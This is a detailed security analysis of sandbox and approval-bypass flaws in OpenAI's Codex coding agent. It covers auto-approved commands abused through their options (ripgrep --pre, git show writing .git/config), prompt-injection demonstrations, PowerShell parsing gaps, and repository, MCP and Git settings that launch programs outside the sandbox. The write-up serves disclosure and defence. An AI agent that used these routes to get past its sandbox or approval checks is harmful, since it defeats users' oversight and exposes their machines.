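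In Overpatch, the operating system correctly enforced the limits from outside the editing tool, but those limits came partly from the patch, which the model had written. The working-directory flaw involved the same error, with `workdir` in place of a patch path. Yomtov's diagnosis of both his findings, "The thing doing the enforcement was sitting inside the thing being enforced," is therefore slightly too broad for Overpatch.

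Smith does not explain how version 0.149.0 changed the calculation. A safe rule would grant write access only to the parts of the requested parent folders that fall within the writable roots of the user's session. A patch that named `/tmp` would then request access to the whole disk but receive it only for the project and the temporary folder, both of which it could already change.

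## Commands wrongly classified as safe

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and OpenAI's own developers found several ways for a command that matched Codex's safe-command list, its built-in list of harmless commands, to write files or start other programs. Some of these flaws arose because Codex checked only a program's name and not its options, and others because it parsed a command differently from the shell that ran it. In one case, the safety check itself could start a program from the repository.

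### How a command matches the list

The safe-command list dates from Codex's first month, and users objected to it almost at once. In April 2025, Moon reported a vulnerability in *fix(security): Shell commands auto-executing in 'suggest' mode without permission*: Codex ran "safe" commands without asking in its default mode, although according to the documentation every shell command in that mode required approval. OpenAI still kept the idea when it rewrote Codex in Rust, so that users didn't have to approve a command each time the agent listed a folder or printed a file.

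In July 2025, the core of the list was ten programs that mostly print text: `cat`, `cd`, `echo`, `grep`, `head`, `ls`, `pwd`, `tail`, `wc` and `which`. Bolin then added `true`, `false` and the line-numbering tool `nl`. He checked `nl` in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, and found no reason there to leave it out.

Codex applies narrower rules to programs that can do more than print. For example, it accepts the text editor `sed` only in a form that prints a range of lines. The `find` command searches for files but can also delete them or write its results to disk. OpenAI's commit history already listed risky `find` options in April 2025.

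The model often sends a whole line for a shell such as Bash to run, and the line can contain several commands. Codex uses a parser to split the line, then checks each command separately. Under a rule that OpenAI added in July 2025, Codex still counts safe commands as safe when they are joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. Codex does not split lines that use more complicated shell features. According to OpenAI's documentation, when Codex applies users' own rules, it treats such a line as a single call to Bash, so a rule that approves `ls` does not approve a complicated script that contains `ls`.

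Splitting a line into separate commands helps only if Codex checks each one. In December 2025, *Refactor execpolicy fallback evaluation* (zhao-oai, 2025) described a flaw that let some commands skip Codex's built-in checks. If a user's rule allowed the first command in a line and no rule covered the second, Codex approved both without running those checks on the second, even if the second deleted the project folder. The fix applies the built-in checks to every command that no rule covers.

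### What a match permitted in 2025

In mid-2025, a match did more than skip the prompt. AGCodex, the third-party project built from Codex's code, preserves the decision in docs.rs' *safety.rs*. Its copy dates from after the July 2025 repair to file editing and still has the working-directory flaw, which places it between versions 0.12.0 and 0.38.0. Leaving aside full access, the code gives these results:

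| Approval policy and machine | Command on the list | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| `untrusted` | Runs without a prompt or sandbox | Codex asks |
| `on-request`, sandbox available | Runs without a prompt or sandbox | Runs in the sandbox without a prompt |
| `on-request`, no sandbox available | Runs without a prompt | Codex asks |
| `never`, sandbox available | Runs without a prompt or sandbox | Runs in the sandbox without a prompt |
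| `never`, no sandbox available | Runs without a prompt | Codex refuses |

Under the Auto preset, shown in the second row, ordinary commands already ran without a prompt, so the list's only effect was to remove the sandbox for the commands on it. A command that OpenAI wrongly listed could therefore do more than one it had never considered. The list was most useful on Windows, which had no sandbox yet.

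The code removed the sandbox because it used a single yes-or-no value, "trusted", for both commands on the list and commands the user had approved for the session. A user may have approved a command because it needed to run outside the sandbox, but a listed command such as `ls` does not need to. The developers had noticed this and wrote in a code comment that, for listed commands, "it would probably be fine to run the command in a sandbox".

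### Trusting a name and ignoring its options

The first flaw of this kind to get a CVE number concerned ripgrep, a text-search program whose command is `rg`. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54558 Detail*, Codex versions before 0.9.0 approved `rg` automatically even when the command included `--pre`, `--hostname-bin` or `--search-zip` (`-z` for short).

Each of these options can make ripgrep start another program. The `--pre` option runs a chosen program on each file before searching it, for example to extract text from PDFs. The `--hostname-bin` option runs a chosen program to get the computer's name, and `--search-zip` runs decompression tools to search compressed files. The first two are more worrying because whoever writes the command line chooses the program, which could be a file in the repository.

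Tenable's *CVE-2025-54558* links the flaw to OpenAI's pull request 1644. OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025), published on 25 July, rates its severity at only 4.1 out of 10, on the grounds that an attack is complex and the damage limited. That looks low, because if Codex ran listed commands without a sandbox, as AGCodex's slightly later copy of it did, the second program would have had all the user's rights.

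The repair covered ripgrep but left the same weakness in the rule for Git. Codex treated a command as safe if its first word was `git` and its second was `branch`, `status`, `log`, `diff` or `show`, whatever came next. A separate check for dangerous commands flagged only `git reset` and `git rm`.

`git show` normally displays a saved change on the screen, but it has one option that sends the output to a file and another that controls what the output contains. Together, these options let the command write chosen text to a chosen file. Pillar Security found that Codex would run such a command without asking for approval, and named the flaw GitPwned. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asks Codex to help write a changelog and points it to online documentation containing a prompt injection. Codex asks for approval before using the download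 tool `curl`, but then runs the `git show` command without asking.

That command overwrote the repository's Git settings in `.git/config`, including one that sets which program displays differences between files. The next `git diff` started the attacker's program with the user's full rights. In the demonstration, this program only opened the Mac's calculator. Developers often run `git diff` to review changes, including an agent's, so the attacker would probably not have had to wait long.

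OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 on 4 February 2026. The change, *fix: unsafe auto-approval of git commands*, replaced the two-word match with several checks:

- Codex skips any general options that come before Git's subcommand and takes the first ordinary word as the subcommand. `git checkout status` therefore counts as `checkout`, although one of the listed words appears in it.
- If the command overrides Git's configuration, Codex no longer treats it as safe, because some settings name programs for Git to run.
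- For `status`, `log`, `diff` and `show`, Codex rejects five options that can write files or start other programs.
- `git branch` counts as safe only if it has no arguments or if every argument belongs to a short list of options for displaying branches.

"Rejects" here means that the command loses its place on the safe list. Codex can still run it after following the usual approval rules.

The change also removed `cargo check` from the list. This command looks for errors in a Rust project without building the finished program, but it can run a build script that the project supplies. It can do this without any options, so checking options would not have helped.

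Pillar had suggested three remedies, and OpenAI adopted a more thorough version of one of them, blocking particular options. Fogel warned that this approach would require someone to audit each of Git's many options. Another remedy, removing Git from the list, would have been safer but would have caused more prompts. The third was to run `git diff` with the setting for an external display program turned off. Fogel acknowledges that this would break the last step of the attack but still allow the unwanted file write.

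According to Mend's database entry, *WS-2026-0013* (2026), the flaw affects every version before 0.95.0 and has no CVE number. Mend rates its severity at 8.6, the same score Fogel says OpenAI confirmed.

### Whether the model's refusal counts as protection

Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026 through Bugcrowd, a company that receives and sorts vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd's staff could not reproduce the attack because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. They asked for clarification the next day, and Pillar sent a video of a successful attempt. Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI on 15 January, and a week later OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a fix. OpenAI paid a bounty on 17 February, and Pillar published its account on 20 July.

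Fogel replied to the triage team that refusal is probabilistic. A model might refuse an instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, and in Codex nothing else would then have stopped the command.

The arithmetic supports Fogel's view. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Even if the chance were one in a hundred, text that reached 500 sessions would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a sentence once will often refuse it again, but an attacker can reword the sentence until it works before publishing it.

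This flaw could be demonstrated without a model. The tests in OpenAI's fix pass Git commands directly to the function that classifies them and check the answer, so they give the same result every time, whatever the model would have done. Model refusals still matter for estimating how often an attack will succeed in practice. A triage team also has good reason to ask for a working demonstration, because without one it could not easily distinguish a real flaw from a guess about the code.

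### Reading a command differently from the shell

Checking options works only if Codex checks the same options that the program receives. The shell interprets quotation marks, variables and special symbols before passing the resulting words to the program, so Codex has to predict the result.

In April 2025, OpenAI accepted a contributor's feature that let users add their own safe commands, then reverted it because the code split each command at every space. A shell keeps a quoted phrase together, so Codex and the shell could divide the same command into different words.

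PowerShell, the main shell on Windows, is hard for a safety checker to interpret. Microsoft's *about_Parsing* explains that PowerShell breaks a command into pieces, then interprets them either as an expression to calculate or as arguments to pass on. OpenAI added safety checks for PowerShell commands in version 0.44.0, using a hand-written parser. This parser did not recognise a construct that makes PowerShell run an inner command and use its result. Bolin found that Codex therefore treated the command as a harmless folder listing with an odd argument, while PowerShell would start whatever program the argument named.

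Bolin's fix, committed on 12 December 2025, made Codex use PowerShell itself to parse PowerShell commands. Codex already used an established parsing library for Bash and the similar shell Zsh, but Bolin could find none of comparable quality for PowerShell. Instead, Codex started PowerShell with a script that parsed the proposed command without running it and returned a syntax tree, a structured description of the command's parts. The change shipped in version 0.72.0, according to release notes reproduced by Silent Install HQ.

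That is also the first version affected by the next PowerShell flaw, CVE-2026-19591. Researchers from the Swiss security company Compass Security found it for Pwn2Own, a contest in which participants attack widely used products for prize money. They used PowerShell's stop-parsing token, which makes PowerShell pass the rest of the line to the program more or less as written. According to the CVE record (2026), which OpenAI wrote, Codex's parser interpreted this token differently from PowerShell. Codex could therefore approve as harmless a Git command that would write a file.

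The flaw probably survived Bolin's repair because Codex still had to convert the syntax tree into the list of words that Git would receive, and the stop-parsing token changes that conversion. The argument checks added in 0.95.0 did not prevent the flaw because they examined the wrong words.

An attack began with a repository whose instructions Codex followed. If nothing blocked the write, the Git command could then change Codex's configuration and make Codex start an attacker's MCP server the next time it loaded its settings. On macOS and Linux, the attack also required PowerShell, which users have to install separately. CISA scored the flaw at 8.8 and knew of no exploitation as of its assessment on 2 September 2026.

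The flaw affected versions 0.72.0 to 0.130.0 of Codex CLI, along with the desktop app. In version 0.131.0, Codex treats commands with the stop-parsing token as unsupported, so it no longer approves them automatically. OpenAI could instead have imitated PowerShell's handling of the token more closely, but that might have introduced new mistakes. Few harmless commands need the token, so refusing to interpret it inconveniences users little.

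Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) lists 2 June as the date the flaw was reported to OpenAI. The fix may be older, because the fixed desktop versions have numbers starting with 26.519, which looks like 19 May 2026. Pwn2Own's organisers normally give the vendor the details at the contest, which would explain a fix before the formal report.

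### A check that could run the repository's program

Using PowerShell to parse PowerShell commands also meant that Codex had to start a PowerShell process to check whether a command was safe. At first, it started a new process for each command it parsed, as Bolin noted when he later changed the check to reuse one process.

PowerShell comes with Windows, but many macOS and Linux machines don't have it. Codex still sent any command that looked like PowerShell to the same parser on those systems, and assumed that any program named `pwsh`, PowerShell's name there, was PowerShell. According to Aikido's *@openai/codex is vulnerable to Protection Mechanism Failure*, the parser could then run a file named `pwsh` that the repository controlled.

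The attacker's program ran before Codex had finished classifying the command, so a stricter safe-command list would not have prevented this. The sandbox would not have prevented it either, because Codex sandboxes a command only after classifying it. The flaw also did not require a real copy of PowerShell on the victim's machine, whereas CVE-2026-19591 did on macOS and Linux.

As of version 0.136.0, Codex no longer runs the PowerShell parser on other systems. Aikido rates the problem as medium risk and lists every earlier version as affected. That range is probably too wide for the `pwsh` problem, because Codex only began using PowerShell as its parser in 0.72.0. Aikido's entry also covers a separate flaw in how Codex accepted local network connections, which may explain the range.

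### Which versions kept listed commands in the sandbox

Fogel writes that commands on the safe list skip both the approval prompt and the sandbox, and calls GitPwned Codex's second sandbox escape. OpenAI, however, writes in its record for CVE-2026-19591 that the approval bypass "does not disable filesystem sandboxing". Both statements concern the same list, and the affected versions overlap.

Much of the disagreement comes from describing different versions of Codex. Fogel's description matches the mid-2025 code exactly. By late 2025, Codex seems to have been deciding separately whether to prompt the user and whether to sandbox the command. On 21 November, *bypass sandbox for policy approved commands* (zhao-oai, 2025) made commands that a user's rules allow run outside the sandbox. This change would have had little purpose if approval of any kind had still removed the sandbox automatically.

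| Codex CLI version | Sandbox for commands on the built-in list |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 code, between 0.12.0 and 0.38.0 | Off |
| 0.72.0 until the Git fix in 0.95.0 | On according to OpenAI, off according to Fogel |
| 0.95.0 to 0.130.0 | On according to OpenAI, but users' bans on reading certain files could lapse |
| 0.136.0 | Users' bans on reading also apply |

The two accounts in the second row conflict. Fogel's demonstration changed `.git/config` on a Mac, but OpenAI's *codex-core* (2026) says that the macOS sandbox keeps `.git` read-only in `workspace-write` mode. With that sandbox on, the write should have failed. OpenAI also gave the flaw the same severity score as the working-directory flaw, which was certainly a sandbox escape.

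OpenAI's own statement, made months later about a range that includes these versions, supports the opposite view. So do comments in the Git fix, which justify the new checks by the danger of automatic approval on a machine without a sandbox. Both accounts would fit if Codex was set to `untrusted` with full access, because it would then ask about `curl` but run `git show` without a prompt or a sandbox. However, Fogel does not name the settings, and describes the sandbox as working when Codex stopped at `curl`. OpenAI's statement is therefore the better guide to how Codex was meant to behave from 0.72.0 onwards, but the demonstration is a good reason to doubt that the sandbox always applied before 0.95.0.

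A smaller gap involved bans on reading certain files. OpenAI's notes for version 0.136.0 list a fix that keeps these bans in force for commands classified as safe. `cat` is on the list of safe commands and prints any file it is given, so before the fix, Codex might have been able to use it to read a password file despite a user's ban.

Fogel's description still applies to commands that match a user's own "allow" rule. OpenAI also uses such rules internally for common harmless commands. These rules have the same weakness as the old built-in check for Git. A user who allows every command that begins with `git show` also allows the option that writes a file, this time with the sandbox off by design.

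### Whether argument checks can be complete

Argument checks are easiest to defend when they list what Codex accepts rather than what it rejects. In April 2025, OpenAI designed such a system, *codex_execpolicy* (2025), in which a policy specifies the arguments a program may have and the fixed locations where the real program may be. The current rule for `git branch` also lists what it accepts. If a new version of Git adds an option, Codex does not recognise it and shows the user an unnecessary prompt, but no security hole opens. The rule for `git show` is weaker because it rejects five known options and accepts everything else, so a future option that writes files would pass until someone added it to the list.

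Codex can treat shell syntax the same way by refusing to classify any form it does not fully understand, as it now does with the stop-parsing token. With all these measures, Codex would automatically approve only commands that someone had examined in full, including every argument.

That would mean more prompts, and OpenAI has already removed some. The Git fix had also added forced pushes and branch deletions to the separate check for dangerous commands, which could require approval even under full access. Nine days after version 0.95.0, OpenAI removed all Git commands from that check because it was blocking ordinary work, but kept the argument checks for the safe-command list.

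The best reason to doubt that these checks can be complete is that a command's effect can depend on things outside the command. This goes further than Fogel's point that invocations, not commands, are safe or dangerous. The last step of Pillar's attack was a `git diff` with no suspicious options, which started the attacker's program because the repository's settings configured Git to run it. A check of the arguments alone would approve that command. `cargo check` has the same problem because it runs build scripts, so OpenAI had to remove it from the safe list altogether.

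A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions, which uses Claude Code as its example, similarly describes rules that block commands by their text as guardrails against accidents, not as security against a program written to get around them.

Codex can fully check `nl` or a line-printing `sed` command because the arguments determine nearly everything these commands do. But Git and Cargo also take instructions from the project, which an attacker may have written. To approve `git diff` safely without a prompt, Codex would have to override every setting that can start a program, or run the command in a sandbox that also confines any program Git starts.

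## Repository settings that ran code without approval

Settings in a repository have also caused Codex to start programs before the model proposed any command. The approval policy therefore did not apply, and the programs ran with the user's full rights because the sandbox, as OpenAI describes it, limits only commands that the model generates. Some of these settings were in Codex's configuration files and others were in Git's.

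### A repository that replaced the user's configuration

Codex keeps a user's settings, and sometimes login details, in a folder named by the environment variable `CODEX_HOME`, which defaults to `.codex` in the home directory. The settings file there, `config.toml`, can list MCP servers. Some are internet services, but many are programs on the developer's own machine, which Codex starts when it launches. This is reasonable as long as the user wrote the list.

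Developers often keep a project's environment variables in a file called `.env`. On 22 July 2025, OpenAI made the Rust version of Codex read a `.env` file from the folder in which it starts. This lets a user store an API key there, but a repository can also contain a `.env` file.

Mill and Vanunu (2025), two researchers at the security company Check Point, found that these features were dangerous in combination. *CVE-2025-61260* describes a repository whose `.env` file pointed `CODEX_HOME` to a folder inside the repository. The configuration file in that folder listed an MCP server. When a developer ran Codex there, Codex treated this file as the user's own configuration and immediately started the program listed as a server, without the developer typing a request. In the demonstrations, the program created a file, opened the calculator or gave the researchers remote control of the machine.

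Codex trusted that program because the user's configuration listed it, and trusted the configuration because it was in the folder that `CODEX_HOME` named. It trusted `CODEX_HOME` because environment variables normally come from the user, but in this case a file in the repository had set the variable. As with the working-directory flaw, the path did not show who had supplied it.

Codex also did not check whether the listed program had changed since an earlier launch. Mill and Vanunu point out that an attacker could get a harmless entry accepted into a shared project and replace it later. The new program would then start whenever a developer updated the project and ran Codex, or a build server ran Codex on the code.

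Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 20 August. Codex no longer lets a project's `.env` file redirect `CODEX_HOME` into the project. Codex still starts MCP servers without asking if users list them in their own configuration.

### Whether version 0.23.0 is safe

Public records differ on which version contains the fix. NVD's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail* (2026) lists "v0.23.0 and before" as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) gives the same range and states that no solution is available. But Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting @openai/codex package, versions &lt;0.23.0* (2026) lists only versions before 0.23.0 and tells users to upgrade to 0.23.0.

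Snyk is right that version 0.23.0 fixed the flaw. Mill and Vanunu, who found it, name that version as the fix and confirmed by testing that it works. The NVD and GitLab records are not independent evidence against this, because GitLab's description repeats NVD's word for word. NVD's description came from MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, and it cites Check Point's article. Whoever wrote the description probably mistook the fixed version for the last affected one.

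GitLab states that there is no solution, but its own list of affected versions implies that anything after 0.23.0 is safe. The error matters little to people who have updated since August 2025, but a security scanner that uses GitLab's entry could flag 0.23.0 without offering a fix. The CVE record still had the old wording in July 2026, according to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database.

### Project configuration after the redirect

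Repositories could still supply settings even with the redirect blocked, because Codex also came to support project configuration as an ordinary feature. A team can put a `.codex/config.toml` file in its repository so that everyone works with the same settings. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, these settings override the user's own, except for those set by command-line options or profiles, which are named groups of settings that the user selects.

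In January 2026, the security company Mindgard reported three settings that an attacker could misuse in such a file. One specifies a program that Codex can start to notify the user that the agent has finished a turn. Mindgard's *OpenAI Codex CLI Notify Field Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how a repository could set that program, which then ran with the user's full rights. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits this finding to Mindgard's Piotr Ryciak.

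A repository could also list MCP servers, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI Codex CLI MCP Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026). Listing them had the same result as CVE-2025-61260 but no longer required a redirect, because Codex now looked for settings in the repository anyway.

The remaining setting determines which service runs the model. Mindgard's *OpenAI Codex CLI Model Provider Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how a repository could redirect all of Codex's model traffic to an attacker's server. The attacker could then read whatever Codex sent, including source code, and reply in the model's place. "Remote code execution" is a little strong for this setting alone, because Codex would still apply the sandbox and the approval policy to any harmful command a false reply requested, as it does when a prompt injection misleads the real model.

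Mindgard published all three reports on 20 January, four days after telling OpenAI about the notification and provider settings and one day after telling it about MCP servers.

The reports on notifications and MCP servers refer to configuration in an "untrusted workspace", which could mean either a folder the user has declined to trust or one that does not deserve trust. Codex once loaded some files from projects the user had not trusted. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks, which are commands that Codex runs at set points such as the start of a session, and rules about which commands to allow. But by February 2026, OpenAI's documentation stated that Codex loaded project configuration only after the user had trusted the project, and the debate shifted to what users were agreeing to by doing so.

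### What the trust prompt asks

The first time a user starts Codex in a folder, Codex asks, "Do you trust the contents of this directory?" In the version that PromptArmor, another security company, examined in February 2026, the prompt warned that untrusted contents increase the risk of prompt injection. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files*, the user could only continue or quit. Continuing marked the folder as trusted and loaded its project configuration. The prompt did not mention the configuration or any programs it might cause Codex to start.

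Suppose Ana is reviewing a job applicant's coding exercise. She clones the repository, starts Codex and sees the warning about prompt injection. She knows that the sandbox and the approval policy exist to contain it, so she continues. Before she types anything, Codex starts an MCP server outside the sandbox, using the applicant's configuration.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the program installed a malicious package. The package searched the user's desktop, downloads and home folder for a fake credentials file, then sent it to the attacker's server. The sandbox's network block would have stopped a command from sending the file, but it did not apply to the MCP server.

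Attackers have already used this kind of pretext. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. The code editor Visual Studio Code then ran tasks defined in those projects.

PromptArmor notes that with `--yolo`, Codex doesn't require the user to trust the project and doesn't load the project's configuration. The option therefore avoided this attack, but it is a poor choice for a stranger's code because it removes every limit on the model's commands.

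OpenAI's documentation also describes a safer option than the ones Ana had. If a user marks a project as untrusted, Codex skips the project's configuration, hooks and rules but still loads the user's own. This would suit someone who wants Codex's help reading unfamiliar code, but the prompt PromptArmor saw did not offer it.

### What trusting a folder permits

OpenAI has since narrowed what a trusted project can change. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, as of May 2026, Codex ignores a project's settings for notifications and model providers, and warns the user at startup, so that a project can't redirect credentials or run notification commands on the user's machine. This addresses two of Mindgard's three reports, but the list of ignored settings doesn't include MCP servers.

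The table shows what the main project settings could do in a trusted folder by the middle of 2026.

| Project setting | What it controls | Effect in a trusted folder |
|---|---|---|
| Notification command | A program that Codex starts after a turn | Codex ignores it |
| Model provider | The server that receives Codex's requests | Codex ignores it |
| MCP servers | Programs that Codex starts at launch | Codex starts them without another question |
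| Hooks | Commands that Codex runs at set points | Codex asks the user to review each definition |
| Rules | Commands that Codex allows, asks about or forbids | Codex applies them |
| Sandbox mode and approval policy | The limits on the model's commands and when Codex asks | Codex applies them unless an administrator forbids the values |

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out that project configuration can affect the sandbox mode and the approval policy, and neither is among the project settings OpenAI lists as ignored. A trusted repository may therefore be able to loosen the controls its user relies on to contain prompt injection. The user can prevent this by setting both on the command line, which overrides the project configuration.

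### Whether the user has accepted the risk

PromptArmor reported the trust prompt through Bugcrowd on 14 February 2026. Two days later, it received the reply "End-user already accepting the risk. This is working intended."

Mindgard received a similar answer that month when it reported that Codex continues to trust a folder after its contents change, because the trust is tied to the folder's path. OpenAI closed the report as informational, with the lowest priority. Its reviewer argued that the user had already trusted the repository and that asking again after each change could cause approval fatigue. The reviewer added that users could face overlapping prompts for the same change if every development tool asked separately.

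There is a reasonable case for this position. Codex cannot reliably distinguish a useful MCP server from a harmful one, since both are just programs listed in the configuration for it to start. The user knows more about where the project came from, and so is better placed to decide whether to trust it. Teams also put MCP servers in project configuration so that new colleagues don't have to set them up. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI also start a project's MCP servers once the user trusts the folder.

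Developers run a project's code anyway when they build or test it, but if Ana asks Codex to run the applicant's tests, they run in the sandbox, without network access. She therefore has good reason to think that merely opening the project is no more dangerous. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, but nothing in the prompt PromptArmor examined would have led Ana to do so.

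In the prompt, OpenAI warned users about prompt injection, which the sandbox is meant to contain, but did not mention the programs that would start outside the sandbox. A user could therefore understand the prompt and still not know what continuing would do. OpenAI's reply is unconvincing for that version of the prompt because people can't accept a risk they don't know about. A clearer sentence and an option to open the folder without trusting it would answer much of the objection.

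Reading the configuration first would help some users, but it is not a dependable defence. PromptArmor shows a malicious MCP entry that differs from an example in OpenAI's documentation by only two characters in the name of the package to install.

### Trust that outlives what the user saw

OpenAI's position is weaker when a project changes after the user has trusted it, because even a sound decision to trust the project could not have taken the later change into account. Suppose Ana trusts her team's project in January. In July, someone with a stolen login adds an MCP server to the project configuration. When Ana downloads the latest code and starts Codex, it runs the new server without asking for her approval.

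Anthropic, which rejected the same report about Claude Code, said teams should catch such changes in code review. Mindgard replied that reviewers can easily miss one altered word in a change to forty files, especially if they don't know that the word names a program to run. A prompt from Codex would at least show the change to the user before the program runs on their machine.

Approval fatigue is a problem for ordinary commands, but MCP settings rarely change once a project is set up, so Mindgard expects most users to see no extra prompts in a normal week. Visual Studio Code already asks for confirmation when an MCP server's configuration changes. In 2025, the developers of the code editor Cursor fixed a related flaw thirteen days after learning of it. Cursor had tied approval to a server's name, so an attacker could keep the name and replace the command.

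OpenAI itself has accepted this drawback for hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs, since version 0.129.0 Codex has calculated a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes, of each hook's definition. It skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition, unless an organisation manages the hook centrally. Version 0.131.0 added a review screen at startup.

Codex requires a second review before it runs a trusted project's command hooks, but not before it starts the project's local MCP servers. In *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, Datadog Security Labs reports that Codex 0.143.0 on a Mac started a trusted project's MCP server before the first prompt. This difference is hard to justify, because hooks and local MCP servers can both start a program that the repository chooses. Adding a second review for MCP servers may take OpenAI little work,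 since Mindgard says that Codex already calculates a fingerprint of the project configuration.

Asking again would not catch every change. A hook's fingerprint covers its definition but not the script that the definition names, so an attacker can alter the script without changing the fingerprint. Mindgard proposes including such files in the fingerprint, which would detect such changes. Even then, an approved program could download different code each time it runs. For unfamiliar repositories, Datadog Security Labs recommends a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials, which protects users even if they were wrong to trust the repository.

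### Settings that Git obeyed

Codex also runs Git for its own purposes, for example to check whether files in a repository have changed. Even these checks can start other programs, because some settings in `.git/config` specify programs for Git to run. The GitPwned attack used such a setting, but relied on someone running `git diff`. In the flaws that OpenAI disclosed on 1 September 2026, Codex ran Git itself, outside the sandbox, so nobody else had to run it.

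CVE-2026-19592 concerns `core.fsmonitor`, a setting that makes Git faster. Git normally has to examine the whole project to report what has changed, which can be slow in a large repository. GitHub's *Improve Git monorepo performance with a file system monitor* (2022) shows one status check that took almost 18 seconds. A file-system monitor tracks changes as they happen, so Git can use its record to determine which files to examine. The setting can turn on Git's built-in monitor or specify another program for Git to use.

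An attacker could therefore name a malicious program as the monitor. According to OpenAI's description in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), Git could start that program without an approval prompt while Codex was collecting information about the repository. The flaw affected Codex CLI on Windows, macOS and Linux, as well as the desktop app.

CVE-2026-19593 affected only the desktop app and involved a different Git feature. Git can pass a file through a program called a filter before storing it or comparing it with the stored version. Some projects use filters to keep very large files outside the main repository. One setting in `.git/config` names the filter program, and another, `attr.tree`, specifies where Git can find the list of files that need it. When the desktop app checked an opened folder for changes, Git could run the attacker's filter. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026),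 this could happen without a trust prompt, command approval or contact with a model, as long as Codex could find Git on the machine.

Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs found the filter flaw for the Pwn2Own contest, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). A second Zero Day Initiative entry with the same title credits Sina Kheirkhah of Summoning Team with finding a related flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) describes the related flaw as a problem with Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at events such as saving a change. A repository's settings could make Git run hooks from a folder the attacker controlled.

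OpenAI fixed all three in the same versions of the desktop app:

| Flaw | Git setting | Affected Codex CLI | Fixed Codex CLI | Fixed desktop app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-19592 | File-system monitor | Before 0.131.0 | 0.131.0 | 26.519.22136 on macOS, 26.519.21041 on Windows |
| CVE-2026-19593 | Filter | Not affected | None needed | The same versions |
| CVE-2026-19590 | Location of hooks | Not affected | None needed | The same versions |

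The Microsoft Store numbers its package differently, and the fixed version there is 26.519.2081.0.

The filter flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, while CVE-2026-19592 and CVE-2026-19590 each score 7.3, although all three have the same ratings for possible damage. The higher score assumes that an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without any action by the victim, but the user has to open the attacker's folder, according to both OpenAI's description and Zero Day Initiative. The filter flaw would also score 7.3 under the assumptions used for the other two.

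### Why an ordinary clone is not enough

Cloning a repository copies its project files and their history, but not its `.git/config`, which holds settings for one copy of the repository, such as the address of the server it was cloned from. Git creates a new `.git/config` on the developer's machine instead. If Git copied the original file, anyone who published a repository could choose programs for Git to run on the computer of everyone who cloned it.

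To exploit the Git flaws, an attacker therefore has to deliver the whole folder with its `.git/config` intact, for example in an archive or as a copied directory. Ana would be at risk if the applicant sent the exercise as a zip file that included the `.git` folder, but not if she cloned it from GitHub. OpenAI advised people who had not yet updated to avoid opening such archives and copies.

A malicious `.codex/config.toml` is an ordinary project file, so one change to a popular project could reach everyone who cloned or updated it and trusted the folder. An attack through Git settings can't spread as far, because the attacker has to get a specially prepared copy of the project to each victim.

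The limit holds only if `.git/config` stays unchanged after the clone. Before version 0.95.0, the GitPwned flaw let a prompt injection overwrite that file in a normally cloned repository. Those versions still had the file-system monitor flaw, so the two together might have made an ordinary clone enough for an attack.

### Turning off one setting at a time

In describing CVE-2026-19592, OpenAI wrote that Codex collected information "without disabling" the monitor setting, which suggests that the repaired version disables it when Codex runs Git for this purpose. The drawback is small, because although Codex's own checks may take longer in a very large repository, Git can still use the monitor when the developer runs it.

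Disabling settings one at a time works only if Codex disables every setting that can start a program. The same would be true for an automatically approved `git diff`. Running these checks in a sandbox would limit the damage from any setting that OpenAI missed.

The danger was also well known by 2026. According to Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, attackers could use Git's status check to bypass the trust prompts in Visual Studio Code before version 1.63.1 and in JetBrains' code editors before version 2021.3.1. Claude Code later had the same problem with the file-system monitor because it ran Git before the user had answered its trust prompt.

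OpenAI did not specify in its description whether Codex CLI ran the monitor program before or after the user trusted the folder. If the program ran before, OpenAI's position is consistent, because it treats starting a program as a flaw only when the user has not agreed to it. If the program ran after, OpenAI treated as a vulnerability much the same outcome that it had called intended for MCP servers. OpenAI could still argue that MCP settings are meant to start programs, whereas users do not expect a check for changed files to start one.

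The fix may also have been incomplete. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that the security company Manifold Security still found Codex exploitable when it published its research on malicious Git helpers. This conflicts with OpenAI's list of fixed versions, unless Manifold tested an older version or a different attack with the same result.

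## Helper programs outside the sandbox

In the Git flaws, Codex itself started a program outside the sandbox. Sandboxed code can also act outside the sandbox by sending a request to a program with more privileges. In 2026, researchers reported three escapes from Codex that used, or probably used, such a program. They involved an optional JavaScript feature, a helper that the desktop app installs, and a GitHub workflow in which OpenAI ran Codex on strangers' bug reports.

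### Why confined code needs a helper

Sandboxed code has to return its results, and it sometimes has to do things its rights do not allow. Developers often solve this with two processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps separate. One runs the untrusted code with few rights and sends requests to the other, which has full rights and selects which requests to carry out.

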